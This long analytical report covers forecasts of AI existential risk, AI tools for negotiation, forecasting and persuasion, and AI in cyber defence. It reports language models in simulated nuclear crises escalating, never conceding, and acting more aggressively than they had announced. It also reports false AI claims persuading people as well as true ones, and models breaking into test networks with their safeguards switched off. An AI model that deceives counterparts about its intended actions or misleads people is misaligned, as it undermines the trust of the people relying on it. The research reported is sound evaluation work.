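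The gap between 2 and 10 percent doesn't cleanly measure the value of delay, because slow progress before 2030 could mean that advanced AI arrives later, when society is better prepared, or that it doesn't arrive this century at all. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, which supports the first reading, but nobody separated the two possibilities.

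Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament raised their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from about 0.2 percent to about 1 percent when they had to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would exist by 2070.

People who work on AI risk give much higher figures in surveys. In a survey with 59 respondents, conducted before a February 2026 meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate was a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. People who think the danger is small rarely build careers around it, so these figures are a poor guide to what experts in general believe.

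Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. According to their summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough harm to kill millions. But the study counted a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

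### Ord's estimates and the yearly figures

In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that the total risk of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, was about 1 in 6 over roughly a century. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen technologies at 1 in 30 and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. He thus thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. They disagree about which non-AI danger an advanced AI would mainly need to remove.

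A probability p over n years is equivalent to a constant yearly hazard of −ln(1 − p)/n, so a 4 percent chance over the 78 years from late 2022 to 2100 is about 0.05 percent a year. In the table below, the first column combines the tournament with Ord's figures and the limit on natural extinction risk. The second combines the tournament with the 2026 panel. The last shows how much higher the numbers are when the threshold is lower.

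| Danger | Extinction or existential catastrophe | A tenth of humanity dies | Smaller disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | below about 0.0001% | about 0.01% (epidemics only) | no estimate |
| Nuclear war | 0.001–0.007% | 0.05–0.11% | 0.05–0.25% (10 million dead) |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.0001–0.03% | 0.01–0.04% | 0.2–0.3% (100,000 dead, including accidents) |
| AI | 0.005–0.1% | 0.03–0.16% | 4–5% (50 dead or $100 billion in damage) |

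The AI row is only for comparing the sizes of the risks. Much of AI's danger is a step risk, so spreading it evenly over a century makes it look as if humanity could escape it by hurrying.

### How far to trust these numbers

Nobody has a track record on events that end civilisations. The nearest test is a set of 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. On these, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1 percent chance of extinction to the experts' 6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI only a 9.3 percent chance of reaching the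 score it did on a mathematics test called MATH, and experts 21.4 percent. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, since some of them doubted that AI would become powerful this century, but it doesn't show that powerful AI would be dangerous. Forecasters have also overestimated AI, expecting it to help the biology novices far more than it did.

Even forecasters with excellent records can disagree enormously. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes eight forecasters who estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the month after March 2022. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest. The wording of a question can change estimates by nearly as much. In a survey of the public alongside the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds instead of percentages, and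 saw different example probabilities, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower. Wording presumably sways experts and superforecasters less, but nobody ran the comparison on them.

The expert groups were also small and unusual. Half of the experts dropped out, and only seven biological-risk experts answered the final survey on pathogens. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters.

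These forecasts also don't describe a world without advanced AI, which is a worse problem for the question of timing. The tournament asked for the overall chance of nuclear war or a pandemic, and the median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was for AGI by 2050. A forecaster who shares that view and gives a figure for 2100 has assumed fifty years of living with AGI. Their estimate for a world without AGI would be higher if they expected it to prevent wars and lower if they expected it to help people make weapons, but we can't tell from the number alone which they expected.

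### A range for the background hazard and for the step risk

Adding the superforecasters' extinction estimates for nuclear war and engineered pathogens gives the lowest figure for the background hazard, about 0.001 percent a year. This is probably too low, because it leaves out permanent collapse and unforeseen technologies, and because subtracting the superforecasters' AI estimate from their overall 1 percent leaves about 0.008 percent a year for everything else. Ord's estimates for all dangers except AI come to about 0.09 percent a year. A defensible range is therefore 0.001 to 0.1 percent a year, with 0.01 percent as a reasonable middle value. The 0.1 percent rate in the earlier worked examples is at the top of that range, and the 0.16 percentage points a year in Open Philanthropy's calculation is above it.

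The step risk is harder to estimate because most forecasts combine the danger of launching superintelligence with the chance that anyone launches it. If someone gives a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century and a 50 percent chance of superintelligence, their implied step risk is about 20 percent, assuming all the danger comes from the launch. The superforecasters' 1 percent, which assumes AGI by 2070, is a sensible lower bound. The 25 percent from people who work on the problem is a rough upper bound, though it includes other causes. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far above this range, based on an argument about present methods, not a survey.

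If we take middle values of 5 percent for the risk from launching superintelligence and 0.01 percent a year for the background risk, launching is about as dangerous as five hundred years of waiting. But none of these surveys included a question about how much another ten years of safety work would reduce the 5 percent.

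## Experiments on whether AI helps people judge and agree

Williams and colleagues surveyed nuclear experts, who could name ordinary policies that would make nuclear catastrophe less likely but doubted that governments would adopt them. Groups often leave a solution unused even though everyone would be better off with it. Whether AI could help depends on why groups don't adopt such solutions.

### Why two rivals can't agree to disarm

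Suppose two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. The payoffs below, with A's first, come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses them for the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which individual and shared interests conflict.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by building. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and B is in the same position. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had restrained.

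A treaty would solve the problem, but leaders may not see that they need one. If each government expects to win the arms race, it may value racing at 2.5 when racing is really worth 1, so a treaty worth 2 looks like a bad deal. Better forecasts could correct that mistake.

Hidden information can also prevent a deal. Say a treaty would give the two states 4 points of benefit to divide, for example by settling which weapons each gives up. Each would accept anything above 1, but neither knows the other's minimum and both have a reason to exaggerate. If each holds out for 2.5, their demands add up to 5 and the talks fail. Each state could privately tell its minimum to an AI system they both trusted, which would report only whether a deal was possible, though each would still have some reason to lie to it.

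Bargaining also takes time and political effort. The treaty is worth only 1 point more to each state than the arms race, so talks aren't worth starting if the time and effort outweigh that gain. With twenty states and a hundred clauses, negotiators can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible packages, but software could search far more.

Finally, neither state may be able to check that the other is keeping the treaty. A state that cheats secretly gets 3 instead of 2. If inspectors catch the cheating early enough, the other state can build too, and both get 1. If the probability of catching it in time is p, cheating yields 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p, on average, which is less than 2 when p is above one half. If AI raised that probability from 40 to 80 percent, the average payoff from cheating would fall from 2.2 to 1.4, and a state would do better to keep the treaty as long as its rival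 did.

Even then, a state that was sure its rival would cheat would do better to cheat too. At 80 percent detection, keeping the treaty is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will keep it. Good inspection therefore reduces the need for trust but does not eliminate it.

None of this helps when the states' aims are completely opposed. Suppose each government cares only about its lead, and so values every outcome at its own payoff minus its rival's. Mutual restraint and a mutual arms race are then both worth 0, and one state can gain only what the other loses, so no treaty could make both better off, however good the forecasts and inspections. Better forecasts might even prevent a treaty. Two states that don't know which of them would win an arms race may both want to avoid it, but a reliable forecast gives the likely winner a reason to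 refuse a treaty.

### Which tools might help, and how they could do harm

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt sort useful AI applications into three groups in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The first helps people understand their situation, through forecasting, fact-checking and help with hard moral questions. The second helps them coordinate, through automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that detects dangerous weapons work without exposing everything else about the people monitored. The third addresses particular risks, for example by automating AI safety research, protecting AI models from theft or detecting new pandemics early. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people can deliberately speed up the development of many of these tools instead of waiting for general AI progress to produce them.

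An AI arms inspector could be especially useful. States often refuse inspections because a human inspector may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. An AI system could in principle examine a site and report only whether the state was complying.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power. They are particularly worried that tools that let people bind themselves to future actions could start a race to extort others.

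To see how that could happen, suppose the states can also go to war, which is worth −10 to each. A might threaten to attack unless B shows restraint while A builds. B has little reason to believe this, because war would be far worse for A than an ordinary arms race. But if A lets a machine that nobody can switch off decide whether to attack, B has to choose between 0 and −10, so it gives in and A gets 3. B would want to make such a commitment first, and if both did so at the same moment, the machines would start a war that neither government wanted. The same kind of tool could make a disarmament promise believable, so its effect depends on what people use it to promise. Even a well-meant commitment can do harm if humanity isn't yet wise enough to choose correctly.

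### Finding common ground

The best-known experiment on agreement used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election. Members criticise the winning statement, the system writes new versions, and the members choose between the original and the revision. Each question takes about fifteen minutes.

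The experiment involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50 percent would mean no preference. The AI had a larger advantage in speed, writing statements in seconds while human mediators needed several minutes. Groups were less divided after the discussion. The system gave minorities a fair share of influence in the first round and somewhat more than a fair share after the critiques.

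The participants were looking for common ground between their opinions, and nobody had to give anything up afterwards. They also had little reason to misstate their views. Tessler and colleagues point out that a mediator that adds up how strongly people feel may reward exaggeration, which is one argument for counting rankings instead. Diplomats would have a much stronger motive to look for ways to manipulate the mediator. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can make bargaining easier among honest people, but weak evidence about whether it helps when people hide information.

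Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the scholar Volpe's argument that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own views. In arms control, a mediator that searches for wording both sides will approve may also find a vague sentence that each interprets differently, and the dispute will return once the treaty is in force.

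Other systems try to include more people. *Habermolt* (2026) gives people AI representatives that deliberate for them, because even when a mediator can combine thousands of opinions, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An older system, Pol.is, has people vote on one another's statements and uses the votes to map where they disagree. Both approaches save effort, but people who took little part in reaching an agreement may feel less bound by it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also notes that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation.

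### Forecasting

AI has caught up with human experts most clearly in forecasting. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on single events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which depend more on judgement and less on looking up past rates.

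However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with people who last took part two years ago. The company has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair, and the institute lists the problem as a caveat.

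Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a newer comparison that avoids this problem. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same questions in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 93 percent of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every AI system. The choice of AI systems also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 AI entrants scored about 12 points a question below the professionals.

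Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Part of AI's advantage is that developers can give a system only the information available before a past event, see what it predicts, change its instructions and try again, whereas a human forecaster can't forget how the event turned out.

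But a government considering a treaty needs to know how the chance of war would change if it signed. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on them. Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the government's question, because states that sign treaties may already be on better terms and might fight less often even without the treaty.

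Accurate forecasts also help only if somebody acts on them. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. The forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the same article, one of Preseen's founders worries that Russia or China may have better systems. In the arms-control example, a forecast that both states trust could show them that they would both lose from an arms race, but a better forecast that only one state has could help it judge when it can safely cheat.

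### Persuasion

A leader who accepts the case for a treaty still has to persuade a parliament and a public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

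| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They lost even after the coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

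In the fourth experiment the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

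That result helps explain why the same skill can either inform people or manipulate them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Telling people many relevant things informs them well if the claims are true and fairly chosen. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. Whether the AI informed or manipulated people therefore depended almost entirely on whoever built and instructed it.

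*Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, even when the AI was instructed only to provide facts and counterarguments, not to persuade. Forbidding the AI to use evidence weakened the effect, but telling participants that it meant to change their minds did not detectably do so. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing the intent to persuade made an AI less persuasive on contested British policies. Perhaps people have more reason to be suspicious when a question has no single correct answer, as is usually the case with questions about treaties.

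Large effects in an experiment may not produce much influence outside it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. People also have to be willing to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants were given a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence of AI changing minds on a large scale in the real world.

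This makes mass manipulation by chatbot less likely in the near future, but it also makes AI less likely to persuade the public to support arms control. The experiments on strangers don't show how far an AI system could sway a minister and an adviser who work through a decision with it, because the two have chosen the conversation and may return to it every day.

### Simulated crises and shared resources

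Several research teams have put language models in the position of the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and secretly chose a real one, which could differ. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

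Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole gap.

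The models could concede in eight ways, from a minimal gesture to surrender, but they chose none of them, even when they were losing. Claude also illustrated the problem of promises nobody can check. Its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

Payne had no human players to compare with, but he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also cites a study from the same year by Rivera and colleagues, in which several models tended to escalate simpler conflicts. These results are good reasons not to let such models make military decisions, but they are weaker evidence about what the models would do as advisers in a real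 crisis, partly because every match in Payne's game ended with a winner and a loser. The game therefore resembles the version of the arms-control example in which each state cares only about its lead and has nothing to gain from compromise. Payne suggests that training may have made the models poor at giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Games about shared resources reward compromise. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which models play fishermen who share a stock of fish. For up to twelve months, they repeatedly choose how much to catch and then discuss it (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). If they take too much, the stock collapses and the game ends. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the fishery going, mainly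 because the others failed to think through the long-term effects of their catch.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, so more capable models may not solve the whole problem. The arms-control example shows why they might not. In a single round with no inspections, a state that reasons well will see that building is better for it whatever its rival does.

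Tewolde and colleagues tested this directly with six models and four games, including the one in the table above. When the models had no way to enforce a promise, every model consistently chose the selfish action. The researchers then let the models play repeatedly, see one another's past behaviour, hand their decision to a mediator or sign contracts. Mediators and contracts worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing.

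A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose A and B agree that if one state builds while the other restrains, the builder must pay the other 2 points. Building alone is then worth 1 point instead of 3, and restraining alone is worth 2 instead of 0. Each state now does better by restraining, whatever the other does, so a selfish but intelligent player will cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful players became more common, cooperation increased.

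This is encouraging for using AI to design agreements, because most of the models explained their choices at least partly by self-interest, so they had not needed kinder motives. But the software enforced every contract automatically, whereas no authority can force a nuclear power to make the payments a contract requires.

### Between the laboratory and a treaty

Reliable verification would help most with the arms-control problem, but none of these experiments tested it. They show that AI can forecast well, write statements that divided groups accept and argue better than experts, but not whether an AI inspector could find a hidden weapons programme while the state was trying to deceive it. In the example above, cheating is worthwhile at a detection rate of 40 percent but not at 80 percent, so the rate an AI inspector achieves could decide whether a treaty works.

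Opponents who try to deceive the system would also cause trouble for the other tools. Forecasting contests mostly use public information that nobody falsified to mislead the contestants. A government that knew its rival relied on an AI forecaster could plant false reports, move equipment for show or test its own copy of the system to find out what fools it. The Habermas Machine's participants stood to gain almost nothing by deceiving it, and Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraisers were competing for shares of a pound. When a country's survival is at stake, leaders may think harder, but they also have far more to gain from lying.

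States would find it hard to trust an AI mediator or inspector even if the technology worked. One from an American company might secretly favour America, and China would have good reason to suspect that it did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the suppliers of persuasive AI could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The two states could build and test a system together, but they would have to agree on the system before it could help them agree on weapons. States also differ in power, whereas GovSim gave every fisherman the same rights. A strong state may do well enough without a treaty that it would reject any fair mediator.

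Governments would also have to use the tools. If experts doubt that nuclear states will adopt even a secure communications network for their leaders, there is more reason to doubt that those states will rely on an AI mediator, which is a much bigger step. Adoption may be easier where no rival has to agree, such as when a government uses AI forecasts to check its own plans.

All these results come from systems far short of superintelligence, and professional forecasters' lead over AI almost disappeared in about a year through ordinary progress. So if such tools do reduce the danger of war, that benefit isn't a reason to hurry the launch of superintelligence. A more capable system might be a better inspector or mediator, but it would also be harder for the parties to check.

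The most valuable agreement these tools could support may be one about AI itself. Forethought gives the example of automated negotiation that helps laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing. An agreement that achieved the ten-year delay in the earlier example would lower existential risk by about 0.9 percentage points overall. Halving the risk of extinction from nuclear war for the same ten years would lower it by less than 0.04 percentage points, even at the highest estimate from the 2022 tournament. However, racing developers face much the same payoffs as states A and B, and each would want proof that the others had slowed down.

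## What tests and deployments show about cyber defence and biology

A treaty between governments does little to stop a criminal gang or a lone attacker. The hope is that AI will strengthen defences against them before it strengthens their attacks. Computer security and biology are good places to test this, because AI already helps attackers and defenders in both. Computer security also has counts of how many weaknesses defenders found and how many they repaired.

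### Why a few months can matter

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files. An attacker has to find one and build an exploit, a working way to use it. Defenders have more to do, because they must find the flaw, confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, and write and test a repair, called a patch. Everyone who uses the software then has to install it. Publishing a patch also gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) describes a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they repair. Users who are slow to install a patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

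Suppose a new AI model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can fix 100 a month. If attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, repairs take ten months and an average of 500 flaws are open during that time, for a total of 5,000 flaw-months of exposure. If defenders get the model six months earlier, only 400 flaws remain when attackers get it. Fixing those takes another four months, for about 800 flaw-months of exposure. The head start lets defenders fix 60 percent of the flaws before attackers get the model, which reduces total exposure by 84 percent.

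If maintainers can fix only 20 flaws a month, the same head start leaves 880 open and removes about 23 percent of the exposure, and finding the flaws faster would not reduce the exposure further.

### A restricted release

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's late-May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in roughly the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

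*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, so they were searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received reports of one minor vulnerability and four false positives. Their lead saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools they already used.

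If Epoch AI is right, defenders could have started much of the clean-up with older models, and the main benefit of the restriction was to keep a large improvement in exploit-building away from attackers. Exploit-building also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves the people who review reports a great deal of time.

The head start did not last long. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. It also said it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release and knew of no other developer that had.

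One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). As a safeguard, Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). As long as the filter works, this keeps the new skills from attackers, but also from hospital security staff who lack special access.

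### Finding outpaces fixing

Anthropic also used its models to search for security flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded how many flaws the company had reported by May 22 and how many had patches. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November 2.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
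|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws still unpatched in November, even if nobody reported another.

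The real position is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the more than 3,000 reports it sent without independent review may be false alarms. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the severity of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger listed 202. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the company was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details.

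There is little doubt that a queue of unrepaired flaws exists, though its size is uncertain. Anthropic says that people can't review and repair flaws as fast as its models find them, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. AI can also write patches, and many Glasswing partners use it for this. But Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them, and a maintainer still has to check that a patch doesn't break something else.

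Companies that own their code can patch flaws much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, businesses using Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. A few months' head start helps these companies a lot, though it may do little for an overworked volunteer.

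### A weakness found before anyone was using it

Flaws are easiest to fix before anyone has installed the product. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message or wrote a program, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

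Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Nobody had to install a patch, and no attacker had a chance to use the weakness. This is the clearest defensive gain in the record. If the scheme had already been in browsers, bank systems and government networks, replacing it could have taken years, and a hostile state that found the weakness first would have kept it secret. Most of the world's encryption is already deployed in systems like these. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that in December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called discoveries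 by AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information.

### The cost of patching in a hurry

Microsoft's monthly security release for November 2026 dealt with 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Each patch changes a working system and may break it. Testing a patch before installing it makes that less likely, but the flaw stays open during the testing.

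Suppose an untested patch has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage. A week of testing would remove that risk but leave a 0.5 percent chance that attackers get in first. If an outage and a break-in would be equally harmful, testing first is better. If AI then makes attackers faster and raises the chance of a break-in during that week to 3 percent, installing the patch at once is better. Outages will increase even though the people responsible are making the right choice.

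Some officials think this is what happened in November. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* lists the outages. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment problems on November 16, and Apple and the NSA had outages the next day. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

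Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some systems did not restart properly after they were patched. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner gave a similar explanation for the whole cluster of outages.

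There is little evidence for Warner's broader explanation. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. The Transportation Department blamed a newly installed router for the FAA's failure. In TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026), the security specialist Findlay Whitelaw points out that timing alone doesn't establish a common cause. The NSA is the only case where a senior official has directly blamed patching. It shows that even a security agency can break its own network while protecting it, but not how often this happens.

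### What attackers could do with the newest models

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

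The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated network without human help in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, puts the number of completed runs at 23. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

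The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

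In a separate test on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category. Very strong defences seem to work for now.

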